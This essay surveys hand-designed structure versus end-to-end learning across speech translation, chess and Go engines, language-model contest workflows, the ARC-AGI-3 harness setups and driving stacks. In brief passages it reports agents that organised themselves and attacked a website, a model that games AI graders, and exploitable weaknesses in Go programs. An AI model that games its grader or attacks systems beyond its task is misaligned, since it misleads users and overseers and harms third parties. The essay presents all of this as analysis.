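The main difficulty for direct speech translation is a shortage of data. *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (Pareras, Gállego and colleagues, 2025) used about 55,000 hours of speech with transcripts in six European languages, but only about 2,200 hours with translations. A chained system can train its speech recognizer on all the transcribed speech and its translator on large collections of translated text. A direct system needs recordings paired with translations, or some way to benefit from the other data.

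Pipelines never had as large a data advantage in speech recognition. A single network learns from transcribed recordings, which a hybrid system's acoustic model also needed. Once Google had thousands of hours of these recordings, the hybrid's remaining data advantage was the extra text used to train its language model. A single network could use that text too, by having a language model trained on it rerank the network's candidate transcripts.

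Developers can artificially create the missing pairs of recordings and translations. Pareras and colleagues had a language model translate the transcripts of existing recordings, then trained speech LLMs on these translations. Some of the models wrote a transcript before translating, as a chain does, and others translated directly. Without the artificial data, the models that wrote a transcript scored about 5 BLEU points higher. As the researchers added more of it, the direct models kept improving, while the models that wrote a transcript did best with a fifth of the data and then got worse.

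The direct models had not caught up overall, even with the artificial data, though they came very close when translating from Catalan. Pareras and colleagues think more data could close the gap. Part of the pattern may come from their training method, which repeated each recording for several target languages and gradually made the models worse at transcribing. The artificial data also came from applying a text translator to transcripts, which amounts to a chain. A direct system trained this way doesn't learn to use tone, because the translations it imitates were made without it.

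Chained systems also let teams reuse strong components. *NAIST Offline Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2025* (2025) got strong translations by connecting Whisper to a language model without further training. Because the interface between components is fixed, a team with a chained system can switch to a better language model the day it comes out, whereas the developer of a speech LLM has to connect the new model to audio and train again.

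Both reasons depend on text being an unusually good interface. People transcribed speech and translated the transcripts long before computers existed, so developers have plenty of examples for the stages on either side of the text. A developer who invents a new interface, such as a standard format for passing goals between modules, will not have as much data.

### Voice assistants and the hidden transcript

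Voice assistants have partly moved away from chained models. OpenAI's first voice mode for ChatGPT, in 2023, used a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser in sequence. In 2024 the company announced GPT-4o, a single network for text, images and audio, which responded faster and could use tone. Google's Gemini models also accept audio directly. But a product can use a model that accepts audio and still chain it with others, and companies publish little about how their products work, so it is unclear whether most assistants in use today still chain separate models.

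There is better evidence about whether direct audio helps. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compares speech LLMs with chains that use the same language model, which removes the confusion in many earlier comparisons. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. The most that a system could gain from using audio instead of a transcript is

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

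the information about the answer that the transcript leaves out. For a factual question this should be close to zero, while for detecting sarcasm it could be large.

When the words contained the answer, one speech LLM, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching chain. When both sorted a news item into the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the transcript in the internal activity of two speech LLMs, which had in effect learned to transcribe speech internally. Their performance fell when he erased the information about text, so they were relying on it.

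Access to tone of voice did not help the speech LLMs much. On recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, a strong chain scored 51.8%, while the three open speech LLMs scored between 30% and 44%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the chain on emotion and clearly better on sarcasm, with 68% against 60%. Nobody outside Google could build a chain with the same underlying language model, so Gemini's advantage may come from a better language model rather than from the audio.

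The chains were more robust to noise. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a statement was positive or negative fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the chain's fell by 2.6 points. He attributes this to Whisper, whose training included 680,000 hours of varied audio. The speech LLMs he tested are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be much better, so the comparison is more useful for its method than as a ranking.

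The chain's transcript also made errors easier to trace. In one question, the recogniser had turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the clue that the answer was in Canada. But in 81% of the errors that Ultravox and its chain shared on the news task, the transcription was correct, so the error came from the language model. An engineer could use such a breakdown to decide which part to improve. An engineer can read a chain's transcript directly because it is the text passed to the language model, but would need research tools to recover a speech LLM's internal transcript.

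## Human knowledge, search and self-play in chess and Go

Unlike speech translators, chess and Go programs can produce all the training data they need by playing against themselves. Between 1997 and 2023, hand-written knowledge of good play almost disappeared from the strongest programs. They still use a search procedure that people designed, because it turns extra computation into better moves.

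### What went into Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of a project that Feng-hsiung Hsu started as a student at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) writes that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran about a thousand times faster. Seeking better play through faster computation is very close to the approach Sutton recommends.

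The 1997 machine had 480 custom chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. It used alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through the moves available to each side, assuming that both sides pick their best option. To save time, it abandons a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined. Few lines reach the end of the game, so the program also needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores the positions where the search stops.

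Hsu suspected that speed alone would not be enough. His earlier machine, Deep Thought, reached grandmaster level in 1988, but in a long match a human grandmaster can learn a computer's mistakes and exploit them. In the slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he lists "Chip speed is secondary" as part of his design philosophy. He planned to build in every evaluation term from chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of chess computers. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped the team tune the result.

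Each chip examined 2.5 million positions a second, and Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need to run 25 to 100 billion instructions a second to match that speed. This works out to 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position, some for generating moves but many for applying the evaluation terms. IBM therefore used a good deal of its computing power to apply human chess knowledge, although a cruder formula might have let the machine search further ahead.

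Sutton is right that massive search set Deep Blue apart from programs that tried to choose moves as people do. But he also calls the approach "simpler", which doesn't fit a chip designed to hold the contents of chess books. Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the victory to several factors, including the chips and how many there were, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The match showed that human knowledge combined with enormous search could beat the world champion. Nobody replayed it with a formula that only counted pieces, so the result can't show how much each factor contributed or whether the search would have won without the knowledge.

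### Go without a formula

If a game offers about b legal moves per turn and lasts d turns, there are roughly bᵈ ways to play it. That is about 10¹²⁴ for chess (b = 35, d = 80) and 10³⁶⁰ for Go (b = 250, d = 150). No computer can search either game completely, but chess programs can stop searching early because their formulas estimate fairly well who is ahead. In Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful rules of thumb.

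Early Go programs relied on hand-written patterns of stones and stayed at amateur level. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, removed the need for a formula defining a good position. The program judges a position by quickly playing many games from it to the end, choosing moves partly at random, and counting the wins, which the rules of Go already define. It keeps these counts in a tree of possible moves and plays more games along the promising branches.

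Programmers still supplied a lot of other knowledge. Fully random games are a poor guide to which moves are good, so the best programs used hand-made features to choose plausible moves in the simulated games. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest, reached a good amateur level this way.

The ratings below are on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score per game is

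1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The AlphaGo programs are all from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

| Program | Knowledge of Go from people, besides the rules | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | hand-written patterns | 431 |
| Crazy Stone | hand-made features, human games | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | human games, some hand-made features | 3,144 |
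| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | human games, some hand-made features | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | human games, some hand-made features | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | symmetry of the board | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search off | symmetry of the board | 3,055 |

The first two ratings come from an earlier tournament than the rest, and the programs ran on very different hardware. GnuGo used a single processor, for example, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 of Google's AI chips.

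### AlphaGo and human games

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a "policy network" to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 29 million positions from 160,000 games. They then improved a copy of it through self-play, and trained a "value network" to predict who would win the copy's games. During search, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

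Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n).

Q is the average result so far after that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The search tries moves the network favours early on, but keeps favouring them only if they produce good results.

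Learning replaced most, but not all, of the hand-made knowledge. The policy network's input had 48 layers of information about the board. Most came directly from the rules, but two recorded whether a move would win or escape a "ladder", a sequence of forced moves that can run across the whole board. Adding features beyond the board position and recent moves helped only slightly, raising the share of expert moves the network predicted from 55.7% to 57.0%.

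At this stage, the policy network trained on human games worked better inside the search than a copy further trained by self-play, even though the copy won over 80% of games between the two when neither used search. The researchers suggest that this is because people consider a range of promising moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on one.

A single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A larger version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a successor beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

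### AlphaGo Zero and what its victory measured

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, ladder features or simulated games played to the end. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random settings that played random moves. At each turn, search turned the network's move probabilities p into better ones, π. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

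(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where v is the network's prediction of the result, z is the actual result, and the sum runs over all moves a. The formula also has a small penalty for large settings. Reducing the first term makes the network better at predicting winners, and reducing the second makes it choose the moves that search would choose. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, using 4 AI chips to its opponent's 48. DeepMind had also improved the network, so the score does not by itself prove that human knowledge was holding AlphaGo back, though people often cite it as proof. In a separate test on a fixed set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

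AlphaGo Master is a better comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same type of network and training method but kept the human games and hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11 and had a rating 327 points higher. Removing human knowledge therefore probably accounts for a few hundred of the roughly 1,400 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. Better learning methods, which people designed, probably account for most of the rest.

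A network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, but trained on human games, was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves. AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned to read ladders only late in its training, though they are among the first things human beginners learn. The early advantage from human games matches Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

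Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 points. Its network alone was still nearly as strong as the complete version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, whereas AlphaGo's policy network alone was rated only 1,517. AlphaGo Zero's network had learned in training much of what previously had to be found by search during play, but search still raised the program from a strong professional level to a level no person has reached.

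### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one, which gave it eight training examples for each position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped this for AlphaZero, along with most game-specific tuning, so that one method could learn Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), as described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

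AlphaZero won 60–40 against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which, unlike AlphaZero, made use of the Go board's symmetry. But AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games and its opponent on 4.9 million, though the opponent had used twice as much search per move in training. The result therefore supports Sutton's advice against building in symmetries only in part, since it shows that a program with enough games can do without the symmetry, but not that the symmetry did any harm. AlphaGo's developers provided better evidence of harm when they noted that forcing a network's filters to be symmetrical can help small networks but hurts larger ones.

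In chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading program with a hand-written evaluation function, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, it beat the champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero ran on 4 AI chips and Stockfish on 64 threads of ordinary processors, so the chess match does not cleanly compare learning with hand-coding. But AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

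AlphaGo complicates Sutton's account of Go. He writes that early researchers wanted to use human understanding "so that less search was needed", and that their efforts proved irrelevant or worse. Their programs lost, but they were right that knowledge can replace a lot of search. Knowledge gained from training let AlphaGo examine thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

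*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learned even the rules. AlphaZero looks ahead using a hand-written simulator that supplies the position after each move, the legal moves and the result if the game has ended. MuZero replaces the simulator with a network that predicts what planning needs, namely good moves, the likely winner and any points scored. It still receives the legal moves for the actual position, and its search is similar to AlphaZero's.

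Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network. Not needing the rules also made the program much more general. It set records on a collection of 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's method would have needed a simulator of each game.

MuZero's plans are also harder to read than AlphaZero's. Each step of AlphaZero's search contains an ordinary board position, while each step of MuZero's contains a list of numbers that need not correspond to the real board, because MuZero is trained only to make useful predictions. A chess player can still set up a board and play through the moves MuZero considered, but this would not be possible in a field without known rules.

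### Stockfish after AlphaZero

Stockfish is still built around alpha-beta search, and people have added a great deal of chess knowledge to it. For example, it looks further ahead after a check and uses the values of the pieces to decide which captures to try first. Until 2020, it also scored positions with a hand-written formula that covered factors such as trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety.

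Neural networks had previously been too slow to work well with alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network added in August 2020 avoids this problem by reusing most of its previous calculation, since a move changes only a few pieces. The network runs on ordinary processors and came to Stockfish from computer shogi. Its developers trained it on scores from moderately deep searches of millions of positions.

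According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the new evaluation roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search per second but made the program at least 80 Elo points stronger. In *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, SamCopeland reported a slightly larger gain.

The developers kept the old formula in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it never did. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note accompanying the formula's removal in mid-2023, describes it as probably the best of its kind but unimportant for playing strength. The formula made up about a quarter of the code, and *SF wiki exploration* quotes documentation that puts it about 250 points behind the network. By then Stockfish used it only for positions that one side was clearly winning, where its speed still helped. In version 16.1, the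 Stockfish team added a second, faster network for those positions.

Advocates of readable AI cite Stockfish's progress before 2020. Stockfish has since dropped its hand-written evaluation function, which was the easiest part for people to read, but it still uses a search that people can read.

Stockfish's main rival has been Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC, the leading computer chess championship, in 2019 and 2020, before Stockfish had a neural network. The two projects then collaborated, and Leela supplied billions of positions to train the network in Stockfish 14, released in 2021. Meta similarly trained small vision networks to imitate a large transformer.

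In late 2022, the Stockfish team reported that its program was winning every computer chess tournament, including the TCEC final. The competing programs have changed a lot since then, so these results are weak evidence about which is stronger in 2026. But they show that a hybrid system with hand-designed search and learned evaluation overtook AlphaZero's general method within a few years of AlphaZero taking the lead in 2017.

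### KataGo and the price of generality

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, brought back some of the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had dropped. Its inputs include information about ladders and groups of stones close to capture. It learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, as well as the winner. These extra targets give the network much more information about why a game was won than a single win or loss after hundreds of moves.

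Wu reported that KataGo needed about 50 times less computation than a comparable program, Facebook's ELF OpenGo, to reach a similar strength. Most of the reduction came from general improvements to the network and to self-play. When he tested the changes separately, the Go-specific inputs and the extra targets each reduced computation by a factor of roughly 1.6, and together by about 2.5. A 2.5-fold reduction is large for a volunteer project, but a developer whose computing power doubles every 18 months would gain as much by waiting about two years.

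Researchers later found that superhuman Go programs, including KataGo, have exploitable weaknesses. They tried to fix these weaknesses with additional training and a different type of network. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but by 2024 none had withstood newly trained opponents. The programs were strong on average but still unreliable against an opponent looking for their mistakes, which is what Hsu had worried about before Deep Blue's match.

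### Why tree search lasted

Tree search is built-in structure that scales with computing power. It is, in effect, a procedure for checking moves by working out their consequences. A faster computer can check more moves, but it does not make an evaluation term such as "trapped bishops are bad" more accurate. Tree search also doesn't need to specify which positions are good, so it can use a better network as soon as one exists.

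The experiments with thinking time support this. AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did. In Go, MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, yet it played better when given more time, up to ten seconds. Search also helped during training. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, a version of MuZero that learned without search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score, despite having a network of the same size and the same amount of training.

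However, across the Atari games, searching more than around 100 simulated sequences per move did not improve MuZero's play. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its predictions were less accurate in Atari than in Go, and looking further ahead is little use if the predictions are wrong. A real-world planner would face the same limit until someone could train a sufficiently accurate model of its environment.

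From Deep Blue to MuZero, search and evaluation have also remained separate. The search passes a position to the evaluator, which returns an estimate of the game's result and, in some programs, probabilities for the next moves. People can read that estimate and compare it with what happens in the game. Programs divided this way have reached superhuman strength, so a simple, fixed interface need not hold a system back. Such an interface is unusually easy to design for chess and Go because their rules define exactly what counts as winning.

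## Hand-built workflows around language models

The strongest chess programs pair a learned evaluator with a search procedure that people wrote, and developers build on language models in a similar way. A workflow, also called a scaffold or harness, is a set of hand-written steps, prompts and tools that directs a language model through a task. Workflows are the closest precedent for a hand-engineered alternative to end-to-end learning, because anyone building such an alternative today would probably assemble it from language models. The evidence on workflows covers little more than two years, and models changed so quickly in that time that few comparisons hold the model fixed.

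### A workflow for a programming contest

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students. The 2024 contest had six problems worth 600 points in total, and contestants could make up to 50 submissions per problem. Each problem has subtasks, which are restricted versions of the problem worth part of its points. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, which combined its reasoning model o1, after extra training on programming, with a workflow that researchers had designed for the contest.

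OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The researchers made a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask, leaving out information about the others.
2. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The workflow kept 256 inputs, each of which had passed at least 75% of those checks.
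4. Software ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped the candidates whose outputs all matched.
5. It scored each group using a learned judge of quality, errors on the generated inputs and failures on the contest's public examples. A group lost points each time the system submitted one of its programs.
6. It submitted the best program from the best group, rotating through the subtasks from the hardest down. After solving a subtask, it discarded candidates for broader subtasks that gave different outputs on the solved one.

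Grouping saves submissions, because programs that agree on every input are probably versions of the same solution. The researchers tuned the scoring by simulating earlier years' contests. A gold medal required about 360 points.

| System | Submissions per problem | Method of choosing programs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | the full workflow | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | no selection | 362 |
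| o3 | 50 | the programs that took the most computation | 396 |

The workflow added 57 points, which put o1-ioi in the middle of the human contestants. But the third row shows that the model had already written programs good enough for a gold medal, and that the workflow could not select them.

OpenAI tested its next model, o3, on the same problems after the contest. The researchers gave it whole problems instead of subtasks, had it write about 1,000 programs for each problem, and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. While working, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of its faster program. This check does some of what steps 3 and 4 did, but o3 learned it during reinforcement learning, without anyone programming it to do so.

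The study shows that a better model could win gold without the hand-made workflow. This looks like a small example of the bitter lesson, since a learned method beat a hand-made one within months. However, o3 had also had much more training than o1-ioi, and on fresher data. The study doesn't report a run of o3 with the old workflow, or of o1-ioi with the simpler selection rule, so it doesn't show whether the workflow would have helped o3.

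Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, show more clearly how much each part of the workflow helped. The o1-ioi model had a rating of 1,807 on its own. Rejecting any program that failed the public examples raised this to 2,092, and the full workflow raised it to 2,214. This simple check therefore accounted for 70% of the workflow's benefit, and the elaborate grouping and ranking accounted for the rest. With further training, o3 reached 2,724.

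### Smaller models kept the workflow

Other developers kept using very similar workflows. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) presents GenCluster, which generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits programs from them in rotation. With GenCluster, gpt-oss-120b became the first open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, to reach gold-medal level on the IOI 2025 problems.

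*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) generated 40 new candidates in each of up to 50 rounds per subtask. The prompt for each round included the official judge's verdicts on earlier submissions and insights from subtasks the model had already solved. As of September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) still used a designed loop, GenCorrect, for IOI 2025 and IOI 2026. The models in both papers had been through extensive reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't necessarily make a workflow redundant.

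The judge's verdicts help explain why, because they give the model information about hidden tests that it could not have worked out by further reasoning. Generating thousands of programs and keeping the best is also a form of search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. These workflows mostly add ways to use computation, and only a few steps, such as dividing problems into subtasks, depend on knowledge of the contest.

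### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. One of them, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem by combining a language model with a symbolic engine, a hand-written program that deduces new facts about a diagram from known ones. When the engine could not reach a proof, the language model suggested an extra point or line, and the engine ran again.

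AlphaProof solved three other problems by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs can be checked mechanically by a small program called the kernel. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into Lean, in many versions, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them. For hard problems, it generated variants of the problem and trained on those alone. People still had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while students get nine hours in all.

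A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit, without Lean or a geometry engine. Google still gave Gemini some general hints on approaching olympiad problems.

General models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO without using a formal language, but that doesn't show that using one is a handicap. The result is often cited as another win for general models over specialised machinery, but the contests being compared had different problems and the 2025 models were a year newer. Systems built on the formal language Lean had also improved. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a system called Aristotle also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. It combines a model trained for proof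 search, the kind of tree search AlphaGo used, and a component that reasons in ordinary language. On the 2025 Putnam, a twelve-problem contest for North American undergraduates, two Lean-based systems solved every problem and a third solved eleven.

### Organising agents

Many current workflows direct agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, had expected that people would have to design how groups of agents work together, much as they design a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) retracts this, citing the bitter lesson.

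His main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Thousands of agents found it in 88 hours, exchanging about 2.7 million messages. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups, moved them to Navier–Stokes partway through, and had its coding agent Codex pass the best ideas between groups. The agents organised themselves within each group.

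This shows that a thin structure can be enough for an extremely hard problem, but not that it is best, because Mollick cites no run with a more carefully organised swarm. In a smaller trial of his own, Codex used three agents to brainstorm an article. When he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it used thirteen, but he doesn't report whether the ideas got better. He also describes an incident in which agents formed teams without being told to and attacked a website. Letting agents organise themselves saves people work, but it also keeps people from deciding in advance what each agent may do.

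Mollick's retraction covers how agents work with one another. Dealing with the people around agents seems harder. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), published two months later, he reports that companies struggle to coordinate small teams that AI has made enormously productive.

For coding agents, there are some measured comparisons of plain and elaborate workflows. Zmiev (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, collects three of them:

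- Dan Luu had agents write an implementation of Zstandard, a compression format, under 26 different instructions about testing. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and popular ready-made sets of testing instructions did worse.
- Kun Chen found that agents did worse when he asked them to write tests before code, a method many human programmers recommend.
- On a benchmark called DeepSWE, a nearly bare program called mini-swe-agent at least matched the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, Claude Code and Codex CLI.

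Luu's comparison is especially useful because it varied the instructions within one task, whereas OpenAI's contest study also changed the model. But the result without instructions was only above average, so some instructions may have done better. The task also used a compression format, which has an exact standard that agents can test their work against, and instructions might help more when success is less clearly defined.

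Zmiev goes much further and argues that each new model makes the previous workflow useless. He dates several of these changes. In his view, separate planning documents stopped being necessary when GPT-5.4 could keep track of a long list of tasks unaided. This timeline is one programmer's judgement, though it fits Mollick's report that instructing models to plan step by step now helps much less than it did. Zmiev concedes that workflows remain useful for small models that people run on their own computers. In the programming contests, too, developers drop workflows for the best models but keep them for weaker ones.

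### How much the setup can matter

The strongest evidence that software around a model still matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model receives no instructions, so it has to explore each game, infer the rules and the goal, and finish in as few moves as it can. The ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the benchmark, tests models in two setups, and the same model can score very differently in the two.

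In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup, called a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it gets too long. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

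| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's own experiment. OpenAI explains that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score nearly tripled and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

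Memory helped more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best standard result.

The 30-point difference is larger than most differences between leading models, so the structure around a model still matters. But the adapted setup gives the model more of its own earlier work without any advice about how to play, and it resembles the conditions in which OpenAI trains and sells its models. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Earlier researchers might well have built such a notation into the system by hand.

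The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much performance an engineered design might lose by using a readable interface. A person can read the notes, while ARC Prize calls the preserved reasoning state "opaque". GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points lower when restricted to notes. This probably overstates the loss, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and a model trained to rely on notes might write much better ones. GPT-6.2 Astra already did better with notes than GPT-6 Astra had.

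According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts that companies may use different settings as long as they report the settings and the cost. Reporting both setups seems best, since one shows how a model does in a common test and the other shows how well it does in use.

Designed workflows also did well in the ARC Prize competition, where entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a workflow built on an open-weight model. For ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, several agents separately write and test programs that solve a puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests guesses about the rules in short sequences of moves, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The system scored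 87% and 76% on the competition's public leaderboards. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training rather than any single component, so these scores don't show how much the workflow contributed.

### Directing a model and checking its work

These workflows direct how a model thinks, for example by dividing a problem into subtasks, prescribing a plan or telling an agent to write tests first. They also check what the model produces, such as by running a program on the public examples or passing a proof to Lean's kernel.

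Directing has become less useful with the strongest models. OpenAI's o3 managed without the subtasks, the agents on Navier–Stokes managed without an organisation chart, and Luu's agents did well without advice about testing. A plan written in advance reflects what its author expected the task to involve, whereas a capable model can adjust to the actual task. Weaker models adjust less well, so a fixed plan still helps them.

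Checking has lasted better, but a better model can take over checks that depend only on a model's own judgement. Most of o1-ioi's checks relied on test inputs the model had written, and o3 learned to do something similar unaided. Zmiev describes a "reviewer" workflow in which a cheap model did the work and referred decisions to a stronger one. He thinks programmers stopped needing it once an affordable model could make those decisions itself.

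The IOI's judge and Lean's kernel are different because their verdicts don't depend on a model's judgment. Lean's role has also grown since 2024, while the geometry engine, which did part of the reasoning, became unnecessary for a gold medal. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Aristotle and another system have each formalised solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the proof is in Lean.

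Better models make such a checker more useful because they produce more proofs than mathematicians have time to referee, and the kernel can check each one without anyone understanding how the model found it. The checker also doesn't limit how the model searches, so a developer gives up little capability by using it. The main drawback has been the work of writing the formal version. One system needed help from two experts to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, and another project needed ten days of guidance from a mathematician.

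Lean's kernel can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement as written. If someone mistranslates the problem into Lean, a model can give a valid proof of the wrong statement. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof. The mathematical gates that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for AI actions also depend on a correct specification.

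Most tasks have no exact rule for success, so developers often use another model as the judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A stronger model can exploit such a grader's mistakes, but it can satisfy a sound proof-checking kernel only by finding a valid proof. Even a valid proof reveals nothing about the goals of the system that found it, so this kind of checking can't replace the insight that readable designs are meant to provide.

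## Modular and end-to-end systems in driving

Developers of self-driving cars have to convince regulators and the public that their systems are safe, which gives them a practical reason to keep parts that people can read and check. But driving has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as driving well.

### The classical stack

A classical driving system is a pipeline with four stages:

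1. Perception turns camera images, radar and lidar (laser range-finding) into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. It also locates the car on a map.
2. Prediction adds the paths that each moving object is likely to take over the next few seconds.
3. Planning chooses a trajectory, which is a series of positions and the times at which the car should reach them.
4. Control works out the steering, acceleration and braking needed to follow the trajectory.

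After a crash, an engineer can inspect the data passed between the stages of a modular system. If the pedestrian was missing from the object list, perception failed. If she was on the list and the planned trajectory still ran through her, prediction or planning failed.

Like other hand-designed interfaces, the list omits information, such as whether the pedestrian is looking at her phone or waving the car on. Learned models replaced hand-written code early in perception, for the same reasons as in the rest of computer vision, and then in much of prediction. Planning stayed hand-written the longest.

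### End-to-end and jointly trained systems

End-to-end driving systems map sensor data directly to a trajectory or control commands, and developers usually train them to imitate recordings of human drivers. Tesla switched from a modular system to an end-to-end one. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said that modules were much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, someone writing rules would have to decide how far a car may cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle.

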